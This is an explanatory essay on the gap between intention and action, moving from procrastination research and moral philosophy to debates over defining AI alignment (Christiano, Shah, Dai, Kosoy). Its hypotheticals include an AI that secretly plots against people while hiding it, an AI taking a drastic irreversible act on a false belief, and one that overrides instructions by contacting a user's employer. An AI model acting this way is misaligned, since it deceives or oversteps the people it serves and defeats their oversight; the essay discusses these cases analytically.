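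Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who intend to act and don't, whom psychologists call "inclined abstainers". Few people do the reverse and act without intending to. Some inclined abstainers simply forget. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young people failed to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% failed when they had to divide their attention. Others remember but miss a brief opportunity, or haven't done the necessary preparation. Some don't track their progress, perhaps because they would rather not know. Few people regularly check their bank balance or the energy their household uses.

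A popular remedy is the if-then plan, or implementation intention. Instead of resolving to eat better, a person decides that if she feels hungry at the office, she will go out and buy a salad. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan ties the action to a particular cue, so that the situation prompts it. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations beyond whatever people gained from having the goal alone. This made the method look powerful for something that takes a few minutes.

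Later work mostly points to a smaller benefit:

- For healthy eating, successive meta-analyses lowered the estimate from 0.51 to 0.33 and then 0.26, or 0.12 after a correction for unpublished studies, as Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, recount. Their own analysis admits only strict if-then plans and finds that people ate about 0.29 portions more fruit and vegetables a day, by their own report.
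- Self-report probably flatters the method. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of planning and health in which the effects ran from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour, and from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively.
- In children, the average is 0.31, but *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026) shows how unstable that figure is. It falls to 0.18 without a group of small studies with unusually large effects, and rises to 0.52 without the studies at high risk of bias.
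- Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Up Behavioral Science Interventions in Online Education*, tested several techniques on a quarter of a million online students. Those meant to help students regulate their own work made them more active in the first few weeks but didn't raise the share who completed their course.

If-then plans probably help, though their average benefit outside the laboratory looks closer to a quarter of a standard deviation than to two-thirds. That is still worthwhile for something that takes so little effort, but such plans are unlikely to close most of the gap between what people intend and what they do.

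### When preferences reverse

The smoker hasn't forgotten that she wants to quit. When she thinks about next month, she would rather be healthy than smoke. When someone offers her a cigarette, she would rather smoke. Psychologists often model this kind of change with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and k measures how steeply the person discounts delay. V here stands for how strongly the reward attracts her at the moment. It isn't the true value V(a) in the definition of the gap.

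Suppose k is 0.1 a day, and a woman can have either 50 on a certain date or 100 twenty days after it.

| Days until the 50 is available | V of the 50 | V of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 | 50 | 33.3 |

Thirty days ahead, she prefers to wait for the 100. Ten days ahead she is indifferent, and once the 50 is available she takes it. She has learned nothing new in the meantime, so the change comes from the shape of the formula. From thirty days away, the extra twenty days raise the divisor from 4 to 6, which isn't enough to outweigh a reward twice as large. When the 50 is available immediately, the same twenty days raise the divisor from 1 to 3, which is enough to outweigh it. If each day of delay instead cut a reward's value by a fixed percentage, the passage of time alone would never change her ranking.

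The formula describes the reversal but doesn't show which ranking reflects what she values. The earlier one seems the natural choice, especially if she regrets taking the 50 and would again advise herself to wait. But she may have favored waiting only because patience is easy when nothing is on offer. Anyone inferring her values from her choices has to decide which ranking to trust.

It also matters whether she sees the reversal coming. *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, compared people who foresee it with people who don't. It used a simpler kind of discounting, in which a person gives full weight to the present and, in the paper's example, half weight to every later date.

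Suppose a cinema shows a better film each Saturday for four weeks, and someone who has to write a report must miss one of them. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, so she would do best to miss the first. But she gives a loss next week only half the weight of a loss tonight. If she doesn't foresee that she will keep putting the report off, she compares losing 3 tonight with half of 5 and decides to write next week. The following Saturday she compares 5 with half of 8 and delays again. On the third she compares 8 with half of 13 and delays once more. She ends up missing the best film, though each time she sincerely expected to write the report a week later.

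If she does foresee her behaviour, she knows that on the third Saturday she would put the report off until the fourth. So on the second Saturday she compares losing 5 now with losing 13 later, which feels like 6.5, and she writes the report. On the first Saturday she can safely postpone it, because she knows she will write it on the second.

Suppose she has no report to write but can afford only one ticket. She would do best to wait for the last film. If she lacks foresight, she waits until the third Saturday and then gives in, since 8 tonight beats half of 13. If she has foresight, she knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so she would go on the second, when 5 tonight beats half of 8. Because she foresees that too, she goes on the first Saturday, when 3 tonight beats half of 5.

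| | Report to write: value of the film she misses | One ticket: value of the film she sees |
|---|---|---|
| No bias toward the present | 3 | 13 |
| Biased, without foresight | 13 | 8 |
| Biased, with foresight | 5 | 3 |

Foreseeing their own lapses in self-control keeps people from endlessly putting off unpleasant tasks, but it can also make them more likely to give in to temptation, because there is little point in resisting today if they are sure to give in tomorrow. A smoker who correctly expects to still be smoking in March may decide that refusing a cigarette tonight would be wasted effort. Foresight is more useful when people can commit themselves in advance, for instance by buying a ticket for the last film in a series before the first one opens.

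### Acting against one's own judgement

In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), Donald Davidson asked how anyone can freely and intentionally do one thing while judging that another would be better. Such actions seem to happen all the time, but they look impossible because people also seem to want most what they judge best, and to do what they want most.

He answered that the smoker makes two judgements. She judges that, given all her reasons, it would be better to refuse the cigarette. She can hold this judgement about what her reasons support without concluding outright that refusing is better. When she smokes, she acts on an outright conclusion in favour of smoking. She doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational because she fails to act on what all her reasons together support.

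Richard Holton thinks the ordinary idea of weak will concerns resolutions, which are intentions a person forms partly to withstand later temptation. In his account, a person is weak-willed if she gives up a resolution too readily. His account differs from Davidson's when her judgement changes at the crucial moment. Suppose the smoker, with the packet in front of her, comes to think that one more cigarette will do no harm. If she smokes it, she is acting on her judgement, so Davidson's puzzle doesn't arise, but Holton would still consider her weak-willed.

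Holton's account fits the research on intentions fairly well. Sheeran and Webb describe people who have second thoughts at the moment of acting and justify indulging themselves. They also report that an intention's stability over time is a better predictor of whether people act on it than how certain they say they are. But Holton's account needs a standard for what counts as giving up a resolution "too readily". A man who resolves to run every morning and stops because he has broken his ankle isn't weak-willed, although his resolution was no more stable than the smoker's.

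### Professor Procrastinate

In "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter asked whether someone should choose the best plan if he knows he won't carry it out. In their example, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. Nothing would prevent him from writing it, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. If he declined, someone less qualified would write an adequate review.

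Suppose a professor is invited to review a book but would never write the review if he accepted. Accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that he ought to decline, because what matters is what would actually happen if he accepted. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him.

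The main argument for actualism is that following the possibilist's advice leaves the editor with no review. Anyone who cared about the book and knew the professor would hope that he declined. The main argument against actualism is that it seems to excuse people from duties because of their own faults, so that a lazier person has fewer duties. Jackson and Pargetter reply that the professor is still at fault, because he ought to accept and write the review and doesn't, even though he ought not to accept. Critics find it very odd that someone ought to do two things together but ought not to do one of them.

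Possibilists and actualists may disagree partly because they ask the question for different purposes. Possibilism seems more plausible as an account of what the professor can be blamed for, while actualism seems more plausible as advice to him when he answers the letter. Anyone who depends on the review has good reason to prefer the actualist's advice.

The professor has to estimate how likely he is to write. Suppose he thinks the probability is 0.8 when it is really 0.2. He accepts because he expects accepting to be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is more than the 5 he would get by declining. But the true expected value of accepting is only 0.2 × 10 = 2. He should accept only if the probability is above one half.

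If the best he could have done is 10, his gap is 8, because he got only 2. If he knew himself better, he would decline and get 5, which would close 3 of that gap. Only better follow-through could close the remaining 5. An actualist who looks only at the choice between accepting and declining would treat 5 as the best he could have done and put the gap at 3. So even the size of the gap depends on whether an agent's options include things it could do but wouldn't.

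His overconfidence is plausible. In the think-aloud study by Buehler and colleagues, students were on average 83.5% sure that they would finish on time, but 43.6% did. At those rates, the professor would expect 8.35 from accepting and get 4.36 on average, which is still worse than declining. This assumes that a late review is worthless, though, and most of the students who missed the date they predicted did finish eventually.

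### Aims that suffer when people try to achieve them

So far, each failure has involved a flaw in planning or execution. In the first chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes cases in which people achieve an aim less well because they try to achieve it, even if they make no mistakes.

Derek Parfit gives the example of Kate, a writer who cares above all about making her books as good as possible. She works so hard that she sometimes collapses with exhaustion and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would only do that if she cared less about her books. She would then find her work boring, which would be worse for her than the exhaustion. If Kate cared only about her own happiness, she would therefore be less happy, even if she always chose the happiest option available to her.

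Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when trying to achieve the aims it sets makes people achieve them less well. He thinks this can be true of self-interest and of the view that everyone should try to make outcomes as good as possible. People who always tried to do the most good might have to give up most of the love and friendship that make life worth living.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* argues that an aim isn't refuted just because thinking about it constantly would defeat it. The theory that Kate should want her life to go as well as possible doesn't tell her to think about her own happiness all day. If she would be happier caring about her books, the theory tells her to do that. It would fail on its own terms only if following it correctly made things worse, and following it correctly includes having whatever motives work best.

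Whether a theory is true doesn't depend on whether it is good for people to believe it, much as a patient's chances of survival don't depend on whether knowing them would cheer him up. So a theory that implies people shouldn't be guided by it may still be true, though one could object that it is useless in practice. Parfit goes further and allows that a theory might imply that people should believe some other theory, if believing it would have better effects.

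A single choice can mislead someone who is judging an agent from outside. Kate's devotion to her work may be her best route to happiness, even though she sometimes passes up an option that would make her happier. An observer who sees only that choice may conclude that she doesn't value her happiness or doesn't know how to pursue it.

### Correct reasoning and wrong action in language models

Language models can also work out the right action and then take a different one. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma2 model to write out the standard algorithm for the button problem, use it to score each button, and then act on the scores. The algorithm adds a bonus to the average payout of buttons that the model has seldom tried. The model's working identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when its working was correct, it pressed the highest-scoring button only 21% of the time.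 In 58% of these cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this at 64%.)

This behaviour may only superficially resemble weakness of will. The experiment provides no evidence that the model formed a resolution or gave in to a temptation. Its training may have left its answers only loosely connected to the reasoning it writes. Consistent with this, further training that rewarded a model for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. The models were small or medium-sized ones from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest systems in use today.

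Even an agent that nearly always does the right thing can fail at a long task, because small errors compound. If it gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets it complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

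The same arithmetic may contribute to the planning fallacy. A student whose thesis has ten remaining stages, each 90% likely to go smoothly, has only a 35% chance that they all will. Each stage looks safe on its own, but a delay at any of them pushes back her finishing date.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. If errors come in clusters, an agent with the same average reliability will complete more tasks without error, because its mistakes fall on fewer attempts. But one error can also make others more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models both the plan and the facts they needed, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Models were more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes,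 and this was true of larger models too. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that models' failures also become less consistent the longer they reason and act.

Correcting errors along the way can make an agent much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors before they do any damage. Only one step in a thousand is then left with an uncorrected error, and the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Checking its work helps as much as making a tenth as many errors would, provided that the agent can recognise its errors and the damage can still be undone.

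## The view that alignment depends on what an agent is trying to do

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano defines an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He thinks such an AI could still fail its users by mistake, like the doctors who told parents to lay babies on their fronts while trying to keep those babies alive.

Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as she can to do what H wants. She may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. She may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. He would still call her aligned, because he uses the word to describe her motives, not her knowledge or ability. Teaching her more about the world or about H would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

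All of these are failures of knowledge, judgement or skill. Weak follow-through is harder to classify. Professor Procrastinate may sincerely intend to write the review he promised, but if he never opens the book, it is odd to say he is trying.

### "Whatever H wants" and "the thing H wants"

Suppose an AI thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls this AI aligned. Whether it is "trying to do what H wants" depends on how one reads the phrase. Christiano intends the reading philosophers call *de dicto*, on which the AI is trying to do whatever H wants but is wrong about what that is. On the *de re* reading, the AI would have to be trying to buy oranges, the particular thing H wants.

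In the opposite case, a machine is built only to buy apples, and its owner happens to like them. It does what he wants, but not because he wants it. As long as his tastes stay the same, he can't tell the machine from a devoted assistant by what it buys. If he stops liking apples and says so, the assistant will buy something else, but the machine will keep buying apples.

An aligned AI would also try to find out what H prefers. When deciding whether to ask, Christiano expects it to weigh how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying H would find the question. It can get this wrong too, for instance by failing to see that H wouldn't mind an interruption.

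In an online discussion that led him to write the essay, Christiano contrasted errors of this kind with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone. That AI keeps its plot secret because it knows people don't want to die, so nobody could describe it as trying to do what people want.

Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise, and expects it to match some more exact concept that may become clear only after much more research. One difficulty is defining what "trying" means for a machine. He thinks a system's aim need not be the objective its developers trained it to meet, because evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible.

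Christiano finds "what H wants" even more problematic. H may want incompatible things, or may be wrong about her own values, like the woman who bought the franchise. He regards clarifying the phrase as part of the alignment problem. This fits awkwardly with his wish, a few paragraphs later, for a term that separates alignment from "understanding what humans want".

The notion also stops making sense at very low levels of ability. He writes that if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with H, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. A program that reads handwritten digits is useful, but it isn't trying to help anyone.

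### Why separate motive from competence

If a surgeon operates on the wrong knee, the hospital's response will depend on whether she misread the chart or wanted to hurt the patient. Clearer charts would prevent the misreading but do nothing about malice. AI developers also need different remedies for mistakes and wrong aims, and better reasoning can even make a system with a wrong aim more dangerous. Christiano prefers the narrow definition of alignment partly because he thinks the broader ones include problems that need totally different techniques and are much less urgent.

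Another argument is that competence tends to improve anyway. Developers have commercial reasons to stop an AI from buying the wrong fruit, since the customer notices and complains. But an AI with a wrong aim might please the customer for as long as that served its aim, so the same pressure might never correct the aim. Competence doesn't improve evenly, however. Christiano himself takes seriously the possibility that AI will be worse at philosophy and at thinking about humanity's long-term direction than at other work, and a well-meaning AI might need to be good at both.

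Good motives may also help an agent correct itself. An assistant that wants H to get what H wants has a reason to ask questions, admit errors and accept correction, while an agent with other goals has a reason to avoid all three.

Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper with the power-grid example, defended the definition as a way of dividing the work. One task is to build an AI that tries to do what people want, and the other is to make it competent enough to succeed. Researchers had more often divided the work into defining the behaviour they wanted and finding a way to produce it.

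Shah mainly argues that errors do less damage under his division. If researchers try to write down exactly what they want and get it slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser may produce something terrible that fits the wording. A slightly wrong motive might matter much less if the AI still lets people correct it, and he thinks incompetence would probably cause small problems. He also observes that humans already manage the motivation part. A person can clearly want to help a friend, even though nobody can say what would be best for a friend in every situation, or reliably do it.

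His division also allows for an AI that learns by interacting with people. Shah later linked it to assistance games, which are mathematical models of an AI that is unsure what a human wants. The AI assigns probabilities to what the human might want and revises them as the two interact. Shah hoped that an AI with the right motive would behave this way without relying on the models' unrealistic assumptions, such as that human preferences never change.

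Shah concedes that his division is informal and that few researchers had worked with it. He suspects that many researchers would say any sufficiently intelligent system can be described as maximising some fixed measure of value, so the problem of defining the right measure returns. He doesn't find this argument convincing.

Shah's claim that incompetence leads to small problems is an empirical guess, and well-meaning humans have a mixed record. The advice on infant sleep probably caused tens of thousands of deaths. But Shah was mainly comparing incompetence with human extinction, and by that measure even the sleep advice was a small problem. He acknowledges that a well-meaning AI might cause extinction too, for instance by building a successor that isn't aligned.

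### What a doctor ought to do when she lacks the facts

Moral philosophers have a similar debate about people who must act without knowing all the facts. A standard example comes from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). A doctor can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A will certainly give her patient partial relief. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Suppose partial relief is worth 60, a complete cure 100, and death −1000.

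| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Drug B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| Drug C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

The doctor is right to prescribe A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug. Many philosophers say that she *objectively* ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure, because someone with all the facts would do that, but that she *subjectively* ought to prescribe A. The verdict holds even if death is given a less extreme value. In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, Feldman (2006) values the safe drug at 75, the cure at 100 and death at −100, and the safe drug still has the higher expected utility, 75 to 0.

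Jackson's case is a good reason not to judge an agent only by outcomes, but a weaker reason to judge it only by motives. Another doctor with the same three drugs might dream that B is the cure and prescribe it. She would want to save her patient as much as the first doctor does, but a dream isn't evidence, so B's expected value would still be −450. The first doctor acted well because she responded sensibly to what she knew, and good intentions alone wouldn't have been enough.

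W. D. Ross changed his mind about a similar question. Suppose a man borrows a book and promises to return it by Friday. In 1930 Ross held that the man's duty is to get the book back to its owner, so even if he packs it carelessly, he does his duty as long as it arrives. By 1939 Ross thought the man's duty was only to aim at returning it. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, rejects both answers and argues that the man should do whatever gives him the best prospect of keeping his promise. Zimmerman objects that if duty depended only on what people believe, a vile act would be right whenever the person doing it thought it suitable, and people in doubt about their duty would have no reason to inquire further.

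Christiano can accept most of this because he describes a motive, not a standard of right action. He can say that the doctor who trusted her dream acted badly but was still aligned with her patient. His aligned agent also has a reason to inquire. If a perfectly reliable test could identify the cure, the first doctor could raise the result from 60 to 100, so she should want the test if its drawbacks amount to less than 40 on the same scale.

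The drug case also shows that "what H wants" has to include H's attitude to risk. Few patients would want a doctor to risk their lives by prescribing B, even though B has a 50% chance of being the complete cure they would most like and A has none. An assistant who only tried to maximise the chance of giving H the best outcome would serve H badly.

Asking what H would want with full knowledge doesn't solve this problem. Muñoz and Spencer's *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* discusses a case in which 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. If she leaves both shafts open, 10 miners will die. If she blocks the shaft the miners are in, she saves everyone, but if she blocks the other one, all 100 drown. She can be sure that someone who knew all the facts would tell her to block one of the shafts. But choosing a shaft at random would save 50 miners on average,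 while leaving both open would save 90. So an AI could do a great deal of harm by acting on every wish it knew H would have if fully informed.

Judging an agent by its evidence can be difficult. Feldman points out that a real doctor could prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, alone or in combination, each with a vast number of possible outcomes. Nobody could list all these outcomes, let alone give each a value and a probability. Christiano's definition has the advantage that an agent can try to help without doing this calculation, but other people still need some way to find out what the agent is trying to do.

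### The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX

In July 2026, an essay posted online presented the Boeing 737 MAX as a real case of an aligned system that killed people. The aircraft handled differently from earlier 737s when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. On two flights, MCAS received false readings and pushed the nose down when it shouldn't have. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157 (Albright 2019).

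The essay's author argues that MCAS did exactly what its designers wanted, given the readings it received. On this account it was "genuinely trying" to do what they intended and was merely wrong about the world, much like the assistant who buys apples. The author replies to three objections:

- MCAS wasn't an AI. The author answers that Boeing could have built the same system with a neural network, and that the example is meant to show only that an *aligned system* has killed people.
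- The aircraft as a whole, including its sensors, didn't do what its designers wanted. The author agrees, but maintains that MCAS itself was aligned, and warns that an aligned AI could likewise do severe harm as part of a larger system that isn't aligned.
- The designers would have wanted MCAS to ignore false readings. The author answers that this standard requires a system to *do* what people want, which is closer to safety than to alignment.

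The author also writes that the outcome wasn't exactly the designers' fault, because MCAS met a particularly unlikely situation. The official findings on the Lion Air crash make this hard to accept. The aviation news service AIN (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators identified nine contributing factors, including flaws in the aircraft's design and failures by regulators, maintenance staff and the crew. A replacement sensor on the aircraft was wrongly calibrated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), and the investigators found that MCAS relied too heavily on that one sensor. Sensors sometimes fail, and Boeing had designed the system so that one bad sensor could trigger it.

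The investigators also criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and didn't understand what was happening or know how to fix it. The investigators didn't state how much each factor mattered, and an extract in World of Aviation shows that they listed the factors in chronological order, not by importance.

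None of this refutes the claim that MCAS was aligned, because Christiano's definition allows for bad design. The more serious problem is that MCAS probably wasn't trying to do anything. An assistant who buys apples for H will stop once she learns that H prefers oranges. MCAS activated repeatedly while the pilots struggled to control the aircraft. An agent that cared what the pilots or designers wanted would have taken their struggle as a sign that something was wrong. MCAS was more like the machine that can only buy apples. It had no representation of anyone's wishes, so it couldn't be mistaken about them.

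Using a neural network wouldn't change this, because a network trained to turn the same reading into the same command would have no more information about what people want. Judging MCAS separately from the faulty sensor doesn't help either. If a part counted as aligned whenever it met its specification, a door that locks itself on schedule with someone still inside would count as aligned too.

It is also unclear whose wishes MCAS was supposed to serve. Albright writes that Boeing used it to avoid applying for a new type certificate or requiring extra pilot training. Boeing surely also wanted the aircraft to fly safely, but the essay's suggestion that the system was trying to do what was best for humanity leaves out the commercial motive.

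The author's main point, that an aligned agent can still kill people, is right and follows directly from Christiano's definition. The advice on infant sleep illustrates it better than MCAS does, because the doctors who gave that advice certainly had aims.

### What the label promises

If an aligned AI can misunderstand instructions, overlook side effects and make moral errors, then people learn little about what an AI will do from knowing that it is aligned. In the discussion of his definition, Christiano agreed that an AI could technically even kill everyone by mistake while trying to do what people want, and he thought any sensible definition would allow for that.

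Even a small error can be enough to make a well-meaning agent cause harm. Suppose the doctor with the three drugs has a test that points to B and is right 90% of the time. B's expected value is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1000 = −10, so she should still prescribe A. She would need to be more than 96% sure for B to be the better choice. If she wrongly believes the test is right 99% of the time, she will expect 89 from B and prescribe it. One in ten patients treated this way will die, even though she has the best possible motives and is only nine percentage points too confident.

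Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the definition, asked how badly an AI could misjudge what people want before it no longer counted as trying to do it. He imagined an AI that infers a user's wishes by a fixed method, which works well in general but misses something the user cares about. Dai thought that some errors must be severe enough to show that the AI isn't really trying, but he couldn't tell which. Vanessa Kosoy, who divides the problem differently, has made a similar complaint. Christiano had no formal definition and suspected that there might be no sharp line. He added that rival definitions have the same problem, since nobody is likely to build an AI that never makes a morally relevant mistake.

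Dai also doubted that a well-meaning AI's errors would be small. It might give people power or temptations faster than their moral development can keep up, or persuade them of bad philosophy while sincerely trying to help. He thought this danger was comparable to that from badly motivated AI, and put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrives fairly soon. Christiano agreed that the problem was real but guessed that work on it would do perhaps a tenth as much good as work on motives. He called this estimate rough, and Dai said he didn't know how to calculate such things at all.

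Christiano's reply to the general difficulty is that he never meant "alignment" to guarantee safety, only to name one problem among several. An AI with good intentions would still need to be checked for competence. He argued that if alignment included everything that makes AI turn out well, then learning enough physics to avoid a catastrophic experiment would count as alignment research. When Filan interviewed him in 2021, he used the narrower term "intent alignment" and described dangers outside it, such as AI changing how people think and talk to each other so that they come to hold values they would now reject.

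This answers the objection that the definition is bad, but people may still misunderstand the word. Dai pointed out that other researchers had been using "alignment" for the whole task of making advanced AI turn out well. Someone who hears that a company has a promising approach to alignment may therefore expect the approach to solve problems it was never designed for, and Dai feared this could lead to serious policy errors. Christiano says he has no strong view on which problem should be called "alignment", as long as the problem of motives has a name. "Intent alignment" is clearer, but many people just say "alignment" without explaining which kind they mean.

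## The view that alignment depends on what an agent's actions achieve

Many researchers call an AI aligned only if running it turns out well for people, so an AI that tried to help but caused a disaster would not be aligned. This usage has some historical support, because the older term "Friendly AI" covered errors as well as aims.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a possible way to build an AI that is reliably benevolent towards sentient beings. According to Alex_Altair's wiki summary of that work, *Creating Friendly AI*, Friendliness was to be the AI's only ultimate goal. Its other goals, including self-improvement, would matter only as means to that end.

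Much of Yudkowsky's design for a Friendly AI dealt with mistakes rather than motives. He thought the programmers were nearly certain to describe the goal wrongly somewhere, so he wanted the AI to treat its ultimate goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is. An AI that took its goals to be correct by definition would see any correction as a threat to them. He also worried that an AI with the right goal could still blunder, which could result in what the summary calls a "failure of Friendliness". To catch its own blunders, the AI would need knowledge, the ability to predict far enough ahead, and a sense of which actions need checking. Building a Friendly AI therefore included building in a good deal of competence. It is less clear whether a benevolent AI that blundered was itself unfriendly or was a Friendly AI that had failed.

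MIRI later replaced "Friendly" with "aligned". According to one account from MIRI's side, "Friendly AI research" had always meant the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct, but "Friendly" suggested that the only problem was giving the AI nice values. MIRI wanted a blander term and, together with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, settled on "alignment". On this account, Russell and later Christiano had a narrower idea in mind, and MIRI didn't notice in time that it was using the word more broadly than they were.

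Christiano remembers the term's history differently. He called his problem "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "AI alignment" after Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested it in an email discussion. Christiano understood Bensinger to mean the problem of getting an AI to work for its developers and not for itself, though he thinks he may have misread him. He also points to a 2014 MIRI paper that applied "aligned" to a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he considers basically the same as his own definition.

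Wei Dai thought the word "reliably" was evidence against this. If H prefers oranges, most people would say that an AI that knows this and buys oranges pursues beneficial goals more reliably than one that sincerely but mistakenly buys apples. Dai also cited an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He believed someone at MIRI, probably Yudkowsky, had written the article, which defined AI alignment as the whole field of research into building very capable AI systems so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Since MIRI had used the word in this broad sense first, Dai thought MIRI should keep it.

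Dai's main complaint was that Christiano's narrow definition of "alignment" moved problems Dai considered urgent into "competence", where they sounded optional. His examples were helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Christiano had defended his definition by saying that the problems it excluded were much less urgent. He partly conceded Dai's point, telling him that he shouldn't have written that because a definition is a bad way to settle priorities.

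He did not concede that the Arbital definition was good. Almost everyone who works on AI believes their work helps it produce good outcomes, so a team that makes an AI better at predicting the weather could claim to be doing alignment research, and so could a team that works on sharing the profits fairly. Dai answered by counting only problems that AI makes much worse or that a change in an AI's design might help to solve. This excludes many problems but would still include the weather team's work. Another participant in these debates proposed a neater test, under which work is about capability if it makes harder outcomes achievable, and about alignment if it makes the outcome more desirable among those that are equally hard to achieve. Improving an AI's weather forecasts is capability work by this test, while teaching an AI that can already forecast the weather to warn people in a storm's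 path is alignment work.

### Four things "aligned" can mean

"Trying or achieving" is only one of the choices a definition has to make. The other is whether the AI should serve what a person asks for or what she really values, and the two choices give four readings, which a participant in an online thread about terminology once listed:

1. The AI intends to do what the person wants it to do.
2. The AI achieves what the person wants it to do.
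3. The AI intends to pursue the person's true goals.
4. The AI achieves the person's true goals.

An agent's actions can achieve something far from what the agent values. Suppose a woman values her family most but believes she values status most. She thinks of founding a firm and tells an AI to set one up for her. Cutting her working hours would serve her real values much better.

| What the AI does | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
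|---|---|---|---|---|
| It sets up the firm, which thrives and takes up her evenings | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It tries to set up the firm but botches the paperwork | Yes | No | No | No |
| It sees that she would rather be at home, asks her employer for shorter hours, and gets her sacked | No | No | Yes | No |
| It sees the same thing and gets her the shorter hours | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The AI in the last row gives her the best result, but it is also the one that ignored her instructions and phoned her employer without telling her. Anyone who finds that alarming has a reason to hesitate over the fourth reading, despite its initial appeal. The participants also disagreed about names. The one who listed the readings used "outcome alignment" for the fourth, while another used it for the second and treated the third and fourth as special cases in which the person wants the AI to work out her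 true goals and serve those. That works if she does want this, but a woman who has said "just register the company" probably doesn't.

When Dai pressed him, Christiano said that by "what H wants" he meant some idealisation that is hard to define, and that he would be happy to say "values" if that were clearer. This moves his view away from the first reading, where the thread placed it, and towards the third. Dai didn't think the change would help, because people use both "wants" and "values" for what someone currently believes she wants.

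*Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* draws a different distinction from those in the list. It uses "aimability" for making AI systems that will do what their developers or users intend, whether or not that is good, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Aimability is close to the second reading. A fully aimable AI could still set up a firm that its owner will regret, or help a burglar pick locks.

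### Kosoy's and Hubinger's divisions

Vanessa Kosoy objects to splitting the problem into motivation and competence because an AI may be far better than any human at some things and worse at others. Such an AI could mean well and still carry out a sophisticated but mistaken plan, with catastrophic results for its user. The split would seem safe if competence were a single scale, because a well-meaning AI at the bottom would be too weak to do much damage and one at the top would make fewer mistakes than people.

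In one of Kosoy's examples, an AI reasons its way into believing that it is probably in a simulation run by another AI. It believes the user in that simulation would approve of some drastic and irreversible act, so it goes ahead, but the world is real. A defender of the motive-based view replied that if the AI could predict that its user would say no, it would hardly count as intent-aligned. Kosoy answered that the AI can't predict this, because its false belief about the world also distorts its prediction of what the user would say.

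Kosoy also gives a more ordinary example. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from how they behave, using assumptions about how behaviour reflects wants. If those assumptions are bad enough, the system will infer something entirely wrong and pursue it. She thinks that whether the system is still trying to do what the person wants depends on how an observer chooses to describe the algorithm, since the algorithm is the same either way.

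The split is also awkward for systems with several parts. The discussants considered a program that imitates a human and consults a separate question-answering machine. One supporter of the split admitted that it wasn't the right way to think about such a system, mostly because the system has no single motivation.

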